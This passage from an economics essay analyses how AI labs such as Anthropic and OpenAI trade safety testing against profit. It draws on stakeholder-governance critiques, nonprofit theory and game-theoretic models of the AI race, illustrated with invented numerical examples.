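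Holmstrom later concluded from 25 years of work on incentives that within firms "it is best to avoid high-powered incentives" as a rule, and sometimes not to pay for performance at all (quoted in Gibbons). Large stock grants to the people who approve releases are hard to reconcile with that advice.

### Directors with many masters

The most serious objection to the weighted-objectives view concerns the discretion it gives directors. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) examine proposals that company leaders should serve employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. They share the worry about harm to these groups, but they think supporters of the proposals have generally offered no method for settling trade-offs, which leaves the decisions to the leaders' discretion. Leaders who can justify a decision by citing any of several interests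 are harder to hold to account. Bebchuk and Tallarita expect such leaders to run the company less well and to do little for anyone except shareholders and themselves.

Many American states have laws that let directors consider groups other than shareholders when they sell a company. Bebchuk and Tallarita, working with Kobi Kastiel, studied the terms of more than a hundred such sales and found that leaders bargained for shareholders and for themselves, but generally not for employees, suppliers or the environment. A sale is an unusual moment because many directors are about to leave, but these directors were legally allowed to protect other groups and seldom did.

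Bebchuk and Tallarita also investigated a 2019 statement in which the heads of large American companies promised to serve all their stakeholders. Of the 48 companies that said who had approved the promise, 47 named the chief executive and one named the board. Bebchuk and Tallarita conclude that the promise was mostly for show. This evidence applies less well to OpenAI and Anthropic, which wrote their missions into legal documents. The statement's claim that all stakeholders' interests are "inseparable in the long term" is a closer parallel, because the two AI companies have made similar claims about profit and safety. Such claims let a company avoid saying which it would choose.

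Wachtell Lipton's *Professor Bebchuk's Errant Attack on Stakeholder Governance* (2020), a law firm's memo defending stakeholder governance, insists that there is a pressing need to abandon shareholder primacy. Even if that need is real, it doesn't show that directors will use their freedom well. Colin Mayer, an Oxford economist who also defends stakeholder governance, objected that the critics had asked which arrangement is most profitable when they should have asked which is best for society. Bebchuk and Tallarita answered that they had asked his question and reached a different conclusion.

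Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, is hopeful about benefit corporations, whose directors have a legal duty to balance several interests. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that only shareholders elect those directors and that courts rarely second-guess them. Hart and Zingales have a similar doubt, since it is hard to sue a board for neglecting a vague mission.

The reply to Strine applies poorly to Anthropic, because the LTBT elects most of its directors. They have less to fear from shareholders than the directors Bebchuk and Tallarita describe, so they are freer to accept lower profits. But the same freedom makes the complaint about accountability more pressing, because the board can say it balanced the interests involved whether it delays a model for ten weeks or not at all.

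## The service as the goal, with revenue as the means

A board with a single purpose is easier to judge than one that must balance many interests, and that purpose doesn't have to be profit. On the service view, the purpose is safe and beneficial AI, and revenue is only a means to it. The idea comes partly from writing about ordinary businesses and partly from the economics of hospitals and charities.

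### Profit as a test

The management writer Peter Drucker argued in *The Practice of Management* (1954) that the purpose of a business is to create a customer. He saw profit as a condition a business has to meet and a test of its decisions, but not the explanation for them. Even archangels serving as directors, he wrote, would have to worry about profitability, despite having no personal interest in money. He also thought we learn nothing about a heart specialist's work from hearing that he wants to make a living, or even that he wants to benefit humanity. This criticism also applies to AI labs' charters, which discuss benefiting humanity at length but give little guidance on how to choose a release date.

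Profit is a good test of service when the people who benefit are the people who pay. If customers won't pay what a chair costs to make, the maker is probably wasting wood. But the safety effort we have called *s* mostly protects strangers, who pay nothing for it. A lab can therefore do worse on Drucker's test by providing more of its service, so even leaders who cared only about service would need another way to tell how well the lab was doing.

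### The hospital that has to break even

In *Toward a Theory of Non-Profit Institutions* (1969, published in a journal in 1970), Newhouse proposed that hospital managers try to maximise the quantity and quality of care. A hospital that asks for gifts and tax privileges because it serves the public is likely to care how many patients it treats. Nobody can judge its administrator by profit, so his pay and promotion must depend on something else. Newhouse suggested prestige, which probably depends more on quality than on size. The theory works equally well if the administrator simply wants to help people.

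The hospital's budget limits how far it can expand, because its deficit can't exceed what its sponsors will cover. Without sponsors, it has to break even.

Suppose a lab can attract *n* million customers by charging 20 − *n* dollars a month, and each customer costs $4 a month to serve. Its monthly profit, in millions of dollars, is *n*(16 − *n*). A profit-maximising lab will serve 8 million people at $12 and earn $64 million. A lab that wants to reach as many people as it can will cut its price to $4, where it breaks even, and serve 16 million people, twice as many as the profit-maximising lab.

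Quality complicates the choice. If the second lab also spends $4 per customer on safeguards that customers don't value, it has to charge $8 and will serve only 12 million people. Better quality may attract more customers at first, but past some point the lab has to choose between improving quality and serving more people. Newhouse pointed out that the managers will then choose the mix they like best, which may not be best for the public. As an example of the effects of prestige, he cited a commission's finding that 30% of the 777 hospitals equipped for open-heart surgery had performed none in the year it studied. An AI lab probably gains more prestige from a record-breaking model than from a safety test that finds nothing wrong, so the same motive could lead it to neglect safety.

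If we treat safety as the whole of the service, we can write the firm's problem in the same form as before:

maximise *s* subject to π(*s*) ≥ *R*,

where *R* is the surplus the firm needs to stay funded. This is the constraint view's problem with objective and constraint swapped, as in the lab that maximised testing while earning at least $84 million. The longest period of testing that the invented lab can afford is the square root of 100 − *R*, which is four weeks in that case and eight if it needs only $36 million.

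The shadow price is also inverted. At four weeks it was $8 million a week, so each additional $1 million of surplus required of the service firm reduces its testing by about an eighth of a week, or a little less than a day.

The firm's own plans determine much of its required surplus, *R*. If ordering new computers raises *R* from $36 million to $84 million, the lab can afford only half as much testing. If *R* reaches $100 million, it can't do any extra testing, and its release dates will be the same as a profit-maximiser's, however sincere its directors are. Anthropic's roughly $895 billion of commitments therefore matter a great deal on the service view. Investors can relax the constraint for a while by covering losses, but unlike donors, they expect a return on their money.

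Other economists have modelled nonprofits differently. Malani, Philipson and David write in *Theories of Firm Behavior in the Nonprofit Sector* that there is "no accepted theory" of how nonprofits behave. The service view plausibly describes some organisations, but we can't tell which from the nonprofit form alone.

### Why anyone would found such a firm

The leading explanation is the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1980 theory of "contract failure", which Hwang and Lund summarise in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (2025). Residents of a nursing home may be too frail to judge their care or complain about it, and an insurer often pays the bill. A for-profit home can exploit this by skimping on care. A nonprofit home is subject to the nondistribution constraint, which bars the people who control it from paying themselves the money they save, so families have some reason to trust it.

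A bank can check whether an AI model follows instructions, but it can't easily see which tests the lab skipped. Contract failure might therefore explain why the bank would prefer a lab whose controllers gain nothing by skipping tests. It doesn't explain why a lab would protect people who aren't its customers, because those people have no contract with the lab that could fail.

In *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) built a model in which even a selfish founder may choose the nonprofit form. The customer pays first, the founder then decides on quality, and no court can enforce a promise about it. A founder who cuts corners saves money but loses some reputation or peace of mind. In a for-profit firm he keeps the savings as cash, but in a nonprofit he can spend them only on perquisites, such as a nicer office, which he values less. He therefore gains less from cutting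 corners in a nonprofit and does it less.

Suppose a firm can produce quality *q* of up to 5 at a cost of *q*²/2 dollars. Its founder feels each missing unit of quality as a loss of $2, so he improves quality until the next unit would cost him more than that. In a for-profit firm, he stops at a quality of 2. In a nonprofit, he can take the surplus only as perquisites, which are worth 50 cents on the dollar to him. Each dollar of cost therefore hurts him half as much, and he stops at 4. Customers foresee this and pay $8 less for every missing unit.

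| | For-profit | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 | 4 |
| Price, if a perfect product is worth 30 | 6 | 22 |
| Founder's net gain | −2 | 5 |
| Price, if a perfect product is worth 60 | 36 | 52 |
| Founder's net gain | 28 | 20 |

When a perfect product is worth 30, the founder does better with a nonprofit, because customers pay much more for a product they can trust. When it is worth 60, he prefers to keep the profits, even though his customers care just as much about quality. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. OpenAI's gradual move from nonprofit to ordinary stock fits this prediction, but the move is explained at least as well by OpenAI's need for capital, which the basic model leaves out.

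The promise also fails if the founder can collect the customers' money, convert the firm to a for-profit and keep the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer thought American law made this difficult enough for nonprofit status to be credible. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company can both pay profits to shareholders, so their customers don't have this assurance. Anthropic's closest equivalent is that the trustees who elect most of its board have no financial stake in the company. Certification is another possible solution. Diamond sellers operate for profit, but the institute that grades many of their stones is a nonprofit. Independent testers could evaluate AI models in the same way if labs gave them enough access.

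Weak profit incentives can lead to waste, because managers who can't keep savings may not bother to make them. SIOE, a society for the economics of institutions and organisations, describes the nonprofit form as worth choosing when the reduction in corner-cutting outweighs this waste. Newhouse was more optimistic about costs, arguing that a hospital that wants to treat more patients has the same incentive to save money as a profit-seeking firm, since it can spend the savings on care. Which view fits a given lab depends on whether its managers want to provide the service or have a comfortable life.

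Staff may want to provide the service too. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), study workers who care about their employer's mission and therefore need smaller bonuses. In a simple version of their model, a project is worth $600,000 to a lab if it succeeds, and an engineer's effort determines the chance of success. If the engineer cares only about money, the lab's best bonus is $300,000, and the project has a 30% chance of success. If the engineer also personally values success at $200,000, the best bonus falls to $200,000 and the chance rises to 40%.

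A good enough outside offer raises both bonuses. If the lab has to pay the first engineer $500,000 to keep her, it has to pay the second, who believes in the mission, $300,000. The lab still saves $200,000 by hiring the believer. A lab that wanted only profit would also benefit from that saving, so a staff of believers doesn't show that a lab's owners share their beliefs.

Besley and Ghatak expect people to move to employers whose mission matches their own. Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TIME reported that he joined Anthropic the same month. This sorting makes an organisation more productive, but it can make the staff resist change. Employees who joined a lab for its safety mission may fight attempts to weaken that mission. They may also have trouble accepting it if the mission comes to require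 their lab to stop.

Hwang and Lund go further than Hansmann. They note that foundations control firms whose products are easy to judge, including the brewer Carlsberg and the car-parts maker Mahle, so contract failure can't be the whole explanation. They argue that a sincere purpose can partly replace control by shareholders. In such a firm, they write, "Purpose drives profit, rather than profit driving purpose." In their account, managers can use the purpose to settle trade-offs, it motivates staff, and people inside and outside the firm can hold managers to it.

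Hwang and Lund's example is Patagonia, a clothing company whose stated purpose is to save "our home planet". Its managers saw that growth was causing environmental damage, so they expanded its repair and second-hand programmes, knowing that these would reduce sales of new clothes. Hwang and Lund also count Anthropic as an enterprise of this kind, but its purpose gives managers much less direction than Patagonia's, because wanting to develop AI responsibly could be a reason either to release a model or to hold it back. Hwang and Lund recognise that people who share a purpose can clash bitterly over it, and they recommend making purposes specific. They also think that a purpose is convincing only if the firm sacrifices profit for it, which is hard to reconcile with telling investors that safety and capability reinforce each other.

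### The case for being at the frontier

Anthropic justifies building the technology it worries about as a service to AI safety. In a 2023 essay, the company argued that the most serious problems might appear only in very capable systems, so safety researchers need access to such systems. A leading lab can also influence rivals and legislators. If it adopts a safeguard and still sells its models, rivals will find it harder to claim that the safeguard is unaffordable. Legislators have reason to listen to a company that knows what a rule would involve in practice. Training leading models is expensive, so the lab needs customers and investors. According to TIME, Anthropic had raised $7 billion in the year to May 2024, mostly from Amazon and Google, and would need more.

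Founders of nonprofits have often reasoned like this. Newhouse mentions hospitals and colleges started by public-spirited citizens, and the Museum of Modern Art, which collectors set up partly because the Metropolitan Museum wouldn't show modern art. Anthropic's founders similarly left OpenAI because they wanted to do things differently. Unlike a new museum, however, a new AI lab may put pressure on existing ones to be less careful, for example by cutting their testing.

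### If a rival would do it anyway

The usual defence is that if the careful lab stayed out, a less careful rival would do the same work. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident and the careful lab's model has a 4% chance. If the careful lab replaces the rival, the risk falls from 10% to 4%. If both release models and the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one is

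1 − (0.90 × 0.96) = 13.6%.

So the careful lab has increased the total risk by entering, even though its own model is much safer than the rival's. To justify entering, it has to make the rival safer as well. The total risk stays the same as before it entered if its influence cuts the rival's risk from 10% to 6.25%. If competition instead makes the rival hurry, raising the rival's risk to 12%, the total reaches about 15.5%.

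The defence therefore holds only if the rival would probably build a similar model at about the same time even if the careful lab didn't exist. The careful lab must also either take the rival's place or reduce the rival's risk by more than it adds, and it must remain careful while competing. If its example lowers the rival's risk to 5% but competition raises its own from 4% to 6%, the total risk is 10.7%, slightly higher than if it had never entered.

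Defenders can fairly reply to this arithmetic that the field is already crowded. With five rivals at 10% each, the chance of at least one accident is about 41%, and a sixth lab at 4% raises it to about 43%. The newcomer can offset its added risk by reducing each rival's risk from 10% to about 9.3%. Publishing a safety technique or helping to pass a law could plausibly do that much. The argument is stronger for a lab that joins a crowded race than for one that starts the race. It also suggests checking whether a lab gives away its safety research even when secrecy would win customers, as a lab that wants to make its rivals safer should.

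Problems arise when the lab counts its own growth as part of the service. A bigger lab has more influence, so a new product, a larger data centre or a faster release can each look like a contribution to safety. The break-even lab in the earlier example doubled its customers to serve its mission. If each extra customer also brings some risk to strangers, a true measure of service would subtract that risk, and the best size might be well below 16 million. A lab that counts the benefits of growth but not the risks will always find a reason to expand. It can also justify any shortcut that keeps it in front as a safety measure, on the grounds that it would lose its influence if it fell behind.

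Any lab can use this argument. If three labs each believe the other two are less careful, all three will conclude that they must race, and at least two will be wrong about being the most careful.

The argument that a lab needs revenue to pursue its mission can be true even if it is open to abuse. Surgeons, for example, rightly say that they need expensive hospitals. We can test whether revenue is still a means by asking the lab what would make it slow down, shrink or stop, just as we can ask a surgeon when she would decline to operate. If no answer is conceivable, growth has become the lab's goal.

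### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to assist a safety-conscious project that neared AGI first, instead of competing with it. Amodei wrote most of the Charter while he worked at OpenAI, according to TIME. OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

OpenAI's promise to stand aside for a careful rival makes sense if the firm exists to provide a service, but little sense if it maximises profit. If each firm's project carries an independent 4% risk, the total risk is about 7.8% if both continue and 4% if OpenAI stands aside. A firm that wants AGI to arrive safely, and doesn't mind who builds it, should therefore stand aside.

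Keeping the promise would be hard. OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious, and a lab that has justified its growth by its rivals' carelessness is unlikely to find one that qualifies. Labs keep their progress secret, so OpenAI may not know how close a rival is to building AGI. Investors who paid for a share of OpenAI's profits would object. Staff might too, even those who care only about the mission. Besley and Ghatak observe that people often value their own part in good work as well as the result, so someone who joined OpenAI to help build safe AGI may be less happy to see another company do it.

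The promise also covers only a race that has one careful leader. If several careless labs are level with each other, stopping to assist one of them would do little good. It would help if they all slowed down together, as Amodei proposed in 2026. Defenders of the presence argument see a joint slowdown as its best application, because a lab can offer to slow down only if it is still in the race.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were two of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. In remarks quoted by TIME, they praised companies' efforts to develop AI responsibly but thought that self-regulation would prove unenforceable "under the pressure of immense profit incentives". They wanted governments to act. A lab that sincerely holds the service view should welcome binding rules, even ones that reduce its own revenue, because such rules would make its rivals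 safer directly, without the lab having to outgrow those rivals to influence them.

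## What each view predicts when competition grows

As competition grows, a firm tends to lose more customers for each week it spends testing, because a rival can release its own model in the meantime and sign up people who might otherwise have waited. The three views predict different responses.

### Three firms in a tightening race

The example that follows is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Three labs have the same profit curve, in millions of dollars:

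π(*s*) = 100 − *ks*².

As before, *s* is the number of extra weeks of tests. The new term, *k*, measures how expensive rivalry makes those weeks. Six extra weeks cost $36 million when *k* is 1, $72 million when *k* is 2 and $144 million when *k* is 4.

Firm A fits the constraint view because it maximises profit but never tests for less than six weeks. Firm B fits the weighted-objectives view, and values each week of testing at $12 million. Firm C fits the service view, and tests for as long as it can while still earning $64 million. When *k* is 1, all three test for six weeks and earn $64 million, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from their release dates and accounts.

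Firm A always tests for six weeks, so its profit is 100 − 36*k*. It earns $28 million when *k* is 2 and loses $44 million when *k* is 4. Profit reaches zero at *k* = 100/36, or about 2.8. Above that, Firm A has to leave the market, find someone to cover its losses or rewrite its floor.

Firm B maximises 100 − *ks*² + 12*s*. The slope is −2*ks* + 12, which is zero at *s* = 6/*k*, so Firm B tests for three weeks when *k* is 2 and for a week and a half when *k* is 4. Its profit rises to $82 million and then $91 million because it cuts testing by more than enough to offset the higher cost.

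Firm C tests until its profit, 100 − *ks*² million dollars, has fallen to $64 million, which happens at *s* = 6/√*k* weeks. That is about 4.2 weeks when *k* is 2 and three weeks when *k* is 4. But a tighter race may also force Firm C to buy more computers. If this raises its required profit to $91 million, Firm C tests for only 3/√*k* weeks, which is about 2.1 weeks when *k* is 2 and 1.5 weeks when *k* is 4.

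| Cost of safety (*k*) | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm C, if it needs $91 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 weeks, $64 million | 6 weeks, $64 million | 6 weeks, $64 million | 3 weeks, $91 million |
| 2 | 6 weeks, $28 million | 3 weeks, $82 million | 4.2 weeks, $64 million | 2.1 weeks, $91 million |
| 4 | cannot break even at 6 weeks | 1.5 weeks, $91 million | 3 weeks, $64 million | 1.5 weeks, $91 million |

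As competition grows, Firm A's commitment to safety stays constant at first and then drops suddenly. Firm B's declines steadily, and Firm C's declines more slowly unless its need for capital grows along with the competition.

Firm A keeps to its testing floor until *k* passes 2.8, so years of kept promises are weak evidence of what it will do in a harder race. Its falling profit is a better signal. Firm A could lower the floor without abandoning it. When *k* is 4, a floor of five weeks would let it break even, and that is still longer than either of the other firms tests.

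The profit each firm gives up for safety distinguishes the views more clearly than its weeks of testing do, but it is harder for outsiders to observe. As *k* goes from 1 to 2, this forgone profit doubles from $36 million to $72 million at Firm A, halves from $36 million to $18 million at Firm B, and stays at $36 million at Firm C.

Growing capital needs can also make the views hard to tell apart. When *k* is 4, Firm B and the version of Firm C that needs $91 million each test for a week and a half and earn $91 million. If each received a $20 million windfall, Firm B would change nothing, while Firm C would lengthen its tests to about 2.7 weeks.

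Rivals also cut prices and take customers, which lowers the whole profit curve. Suppose *k* stays at 1 and the most a lab can earn falls from $100 million to $80 million. Firms A and B still test for six weeks and earn $44 million. Firm C needs $64 million, so it has to cut its tests to four weeks. If the peak falls to $64 million, it can't do any extra testing. The service firm therefore cuts testing less than the weighing firm when safety gets more expensive, but more when profits fall across the board, so a prediction about competition has to specify which is happening.

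### Selection and shrinking profits

The economist Armen Alchian argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950) that we can predict much about an industry without knowing what its managers want. Profitable firms survive, loss-making ones disappear, and others copy the survivors. A surviving manager may have been lucky or cared about something other than money. On this account, the market could push labs towards low safety levels even if every founder were sincere about putting safety first.

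Alchian's condition for survival is a positive profit, though, which a firm can earn without maximizing profit. All three firms meet this condition when *k* is 2. The pressure on them comes more from growth. Suppose a fourth lab does no extra testing and earns the full $100 million, and all four labs spend their profits on computers. The fourth lab will buy more than a third of the new machines, and Firm A about a tenth. The industry's average safety level then falls even though no firm has changed its policy. Selection becomes much harsher if new entrants push the whole profit curve down until a lab that does no extra testing only just breaks even, because every lab that does extra testing then loses money.

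Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, describes a milder mechanism with the same result. His business owners value ethical conduct, but as a normal good, which people buy more of as they get richer. If one firm cuts its prices by hiring children, who are cheaper, its competitors must hire children too or go out of business. In a less extreme case, the competitors' profits fall and they become less willing to pay for an adult workforce.

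Firm B's fixed weight of $12 million a week leaves this out. If the peak of the curve falls to $80 million and Firm B's owners feel poorer, they might value a week of tests at only $8 million, and the firm would test for four weeks instead of six. Firm B could then cut testing either because safety became more expensive or because profits fell.

Shleifer's main point is that people blame greed for conduct that competition can explain. Firm B's testing falls by three quarters as *k* goes from 1 to 4, even though its owners care about safety as much as before. A decline in a lab's safety level is therefore poor evidence that its founders care less about safety.

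Shleifer also discusses organisations that resemble Firm C. Derek Bok, a former president of Harvard, had criticised universities for running commercial sports programmes, research ventures and online courses. Shleifer replies that universities compete fiercely for staff and students, so when one earns commercial income to pay for them, others feel they must do the same. This can happen even if no university wants money for its own sake. AI labs compete for researchers and computing power in much the same way, so a race can increase how much profit Firm C needs.

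Shleifer still expects competition to improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and richer societies will pay more for ethical behaviour. This argument is plausible for child labour but less reassuring for an accident too large for later generations to repair.

### A case where competition makes no difference

The strongest challenge to these arguments is *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023). It proves that, under certain conditions, the intensity of competition does not affect how ethically a firm behaves, even when its customers prefer the less ethical product.

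Suppose a lab charges $12 a month for a chatbot that costs $4 to run. A filter that blocks dangerous requests would annoy each customer as much as a $2 price rise. The lab's owners value the harm it prevents at $3 per customer. The lab can add the filter, cut its price to $10 and keep every customer. It gives up $2 of profit per customer for something its owners value at $3, so it adds the filter. If rivals had forced the price down to $8, the lab would still add the filter and charge $6, because the trade would be the same.

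When competition grows, customers are quicker to leave a lab that annoys them, but the lab also makes less profit on each customer, so it loses less when one leaves. Dewatripont and Tirole show that these two effects cancel exactly. In the three-firm example, this would mean that a tougher market needn't raise *k*.

The proof needs to assume that firms are free to change their prices, that they care about harm in proportion to how much they sell, and that the cost of behaving ethically also grows in proportion to sales.

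A filter that inconveniences each user roughly satisfies the condition about costs, but a delayed release or a team that looks for dangerous behaviour doesn't. Suppose the lab wants a monitoring team that costs $6 million a month however many customers it has, and the owners value the team at $3 per customer. With 8 million customers, the team costs 75 cents per customer, so the lab keeps it. If new rivals leave the lab with 1.5 million customers, the team costs $4 per customer, and the lab will drop it. The assumption about harm is also doubtful, because one customer with a dangerous model might do as much damage as thousands. The result therefore applies better to everyday refusals than to the decision to release a model.

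Price flexibility fails when competition is intense. If rivals push the chatbot's price down to $5, a lab that adds the filter has to charge $3 to keep its customers, and it loses a dollar on each one. A lab that has to break even can't do this, however much its owners care about safety.

Dewatripont and Tirole conclude that nonprofits and highly ethical firms, both of which may already be pricing at cost, behave better than other firms at moderate levels of competition. As competition becomes very intense, and if customers prefer the less ethical product, they all converge on the behaviour of the least ethical for-profit firm. The entry of a single for-profit can be enough to lower the standard of behaviour in a whole market of nonprofits to its own.

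Some ethical behaviour survives even when competition grows, because an ethical firm still saves money when its employees accept lower wages or its investors accept lower returns.

Ponthière and Stevens are more pessimistic in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*. They argue that markets transmit moral values imperfectly, so firms take too few moral actions even when some suppliers are highly ethical, and that competition drives those suppliers out. On their account, competition would drive Firm A out of the market rather than lead it to rewrite its floor, as the other account predicts.

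### Models of the AI race

General theories of competition leave out the possibility that one AI lab's catastrophe could ruin its rivals as well. Economists have begun to build models that include it. In most of these models, labs care only about profit or winning, so the models describe the pressure that a charter has to withstand but not how a lab with a charter would respond.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an influential early model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team decides how many precautions to take, and precautions slow it down. Disaster is more likely if the winner took few precautions. The model implies that extra teams, and greater enmity between them, can increase the danger, and that teams may take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities.

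Later models disagree about the effect of adding competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. With enough firms, they race even though each expects to lose by building AGI. In Polborn (2025), an earlier model by one of the same economists, the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but additional ones make everyone less reckless. The most reckless competitor alone determines which levels of activity can last in that model. There is therefore no general theoretical answer to whether another lab would make the existing ones more careless.

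Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much the race might matter. Each of *N* labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of them all, and a lab that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. Racing labs will accept another month of delay only if it would reduce the accumulated hazard of catastrophe, across the industry, by at least

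*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is now the prize's share of everything at stake, not the profit function. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, which add up to about 8.3%. If the labs decided jointly, they would accept a month's delay that reduced the hazard by only 0.25%.

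*N* multiplies the discount rate in the smaller term because each of three equal labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The larger term exists because each lab hopes to take the prize from the others. If the labs decide jointly, neither cause applies, because they count all the danger and one of them will get the prize however slowly they move.

In Gan's main scenario, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that is best for the labs, this takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Both the 75% and the speed of the race are assumptions borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan starts from a 25% chance instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. If the starting chance is below about 12%,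 no value of κ makes labs race at the speed the scenario assumes. The comparison between racing and coordination is therefore more useful than the figures for either.

Gan also considers a single lab that slows down alone, which is roughly Firm A's position. If one lab adopts the very slow pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capabilities from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it applied to everyone, so in this model the excuse that "someone else will do it anyway" is mostly but not entirely right.

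People find that excuse persuasive. Dewatripont and Tirole describe an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which a participant could give up €10 to save a mouse. In another version, the mouse could be saved only if eight people all gave up the money, and many more people kept it. A safety team may face the same reaction when it has to persuade colleagues to wait while several rivals continue.

In Gan's model a voluntary promise to go slowly doesn't hold, because each lab sets one speed and would gain by setting a higher one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. The danger grows as the leading firm's capabilities move further ahead of what safety research can handle. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may settle into either racing or restraint,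 and when it is high only restraint lasts. Faster safety research and more patient firms also favour restraint.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit, and they hold back because a disaster would end it. A joint slowdown by real labs would therefore be weak evidence that any of them puts safety first. Secrecy is also dangerous in this model, because a firm that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach a different conclusion about information. In their model the teams choose once, so knowing that the race is close can only change how much risk they take. When firms can keep adjusting, they can also use what they know to respond to a rival that stops holding back.

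Competition can even make firms delay a release. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that decide whether to release a possibly unsafe technology now or test it first. Releasing early wins a larger share of the market, which can push both firms to release too soon. But if their technologies are similar, each can also learn from the other's experience, so both may wait for the other to take the risk. In the three-firm example, a benefit from watching others would lower *k*. This argument assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm, which may not be true of an AI model that has leaked or escaped control.

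These models simplify in other ways. Gan holds safety effort fixed in the main results. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists similar limits in its model, which has two identical players who can't choose how quickly they learn about safety. The three views disagree most about that choice.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind led participants to choose the unsafe option. The researchers had also planned to compare levels of risk, but the data didn't support the difference they expected. A two-person game is weak evidence about companies, but it suggests looking at what a lab does just after a rival overtakes it, as well as at its average conduct.

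### What softens the pressure

Market power helps all three firms if it makes delay cheaper. A lab whose customers are slow to leave might face a *k* of 2 instead of 4. Firm A would then make a profit of $28 million instead of a loss, Firm B would test for three weeks instead of one and a half, and Firm C would test for 4.2 weeks instead of three. Shleifer thinks appeals to conscience work best on organisations with money to spare, such as Nike, which profits from its name, or the wealthiest universities. They rarely work on firms struggling to survive.

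High prices alone may not make firms safer, however. Dewatripont and Tirole find that, under their assumptions, firms that collude to raise prices choose the same level of ethics as firms that compete. The two economists would rather protect nonprofits and highly ethical firms from intense competition, or change how companies are governed, than weaken competition generally.

Customers who pay for safety raise *x₀*, the point at which safety stops being profitable. Suppose *k* is 4 and customers begin to reward the first two of Firm A's six weeks of testing, while the profit curve otherwise keeps its shape. Only the other four weeks now reduce profit, by 4 × 16 = $64 million, so Firm A earns $36 million instead of losing $44 million. Firms B and C each add the two profitable weeks to the tests they were already running. Competition can then increase safety. Dewatripont and Tirole show that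 where prices are fixed and buyers reward ethics, more competition produces more ethical behaviour. Shleifer doubts that buyers will reward ethics soon enough, since most people want cheaper shoes and don't ask who made them.

Patient investors, who will wait longer for a return or accept a smaller one, don't need to set conditions to help a lab that already wants to spend the money on safety. When *k* is 4, Firm A could keep its six-week floor if investors covered its loss of $44 million on each model, and Firm C would test for four weeks instead of three if it needed to earn only $36 million. Firm B wouldn't change, because no minimum profit was holding it back. A lab like Firm B, which weighs safety against profit, needs a reward for each extra week of tests. If investors accepted $4 million less for every extra week, Firm B would in effect value each week at $16 million, and when *k*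 is 2 it would test for four weeks instead of three.

A common rule addresses the problem more directly. If every lab has to test for six weeks, none loses customers to a rival that tested for less time, and much of the cost measured by *k* disappears. Firm A then has less reason to rewrite its floor, and Firms B and C have to meet the same standard. But Shleifer warns that governments often fail to stop practices that cut costs, especially where enforcement is weak. A national rule also doesn't bind foreign labs.

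The rule also has to cover what labs compete on. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit speed. Suppose its audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%. In the model, labs respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance falls to about 4%.

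Making labs pay for harm wouldn't be enough by itself. Choi and colleagues find that well-designed liability can make the labs' joint interest match society's, but each lab may still want to release before the other. They suggest reducing the advantage of releasing first, and regulating releases directly where that isn't possible.

Rivals could also agree to slow down. American competition law is an obstacle, since many agreements between competitors are legally suspect. Gan argues for distinguishing agreements on research speed and safety standards from agreements on prices, but does not claim that an exemption would be harmless. Dewatripont and Tirole's result on collusion supports the distinction, because an agreement to charge more gives a lab no extra reason to be careful.

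Cheating is the harder problem, because if all labs slow down equally, a lab that secretly speeds up improves its chance of winning. Gan shows that the temptation to cheat would disappear if every lab published its capability research immediately, since nobody could then get ahead, but in practice publication comes late and also reaches foreign rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's result on hidden progress suggests a more limited remedy, in which labs let their rivals, or an inspector their rivals trust, see how capable their unreleased models are.

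## The capped-profit company

A lab that needs more computers every year has to raise money for them, and most funders want a share of the profits. In 2019 OpenAI tried to take investors' money without running the company primarily for their profit.

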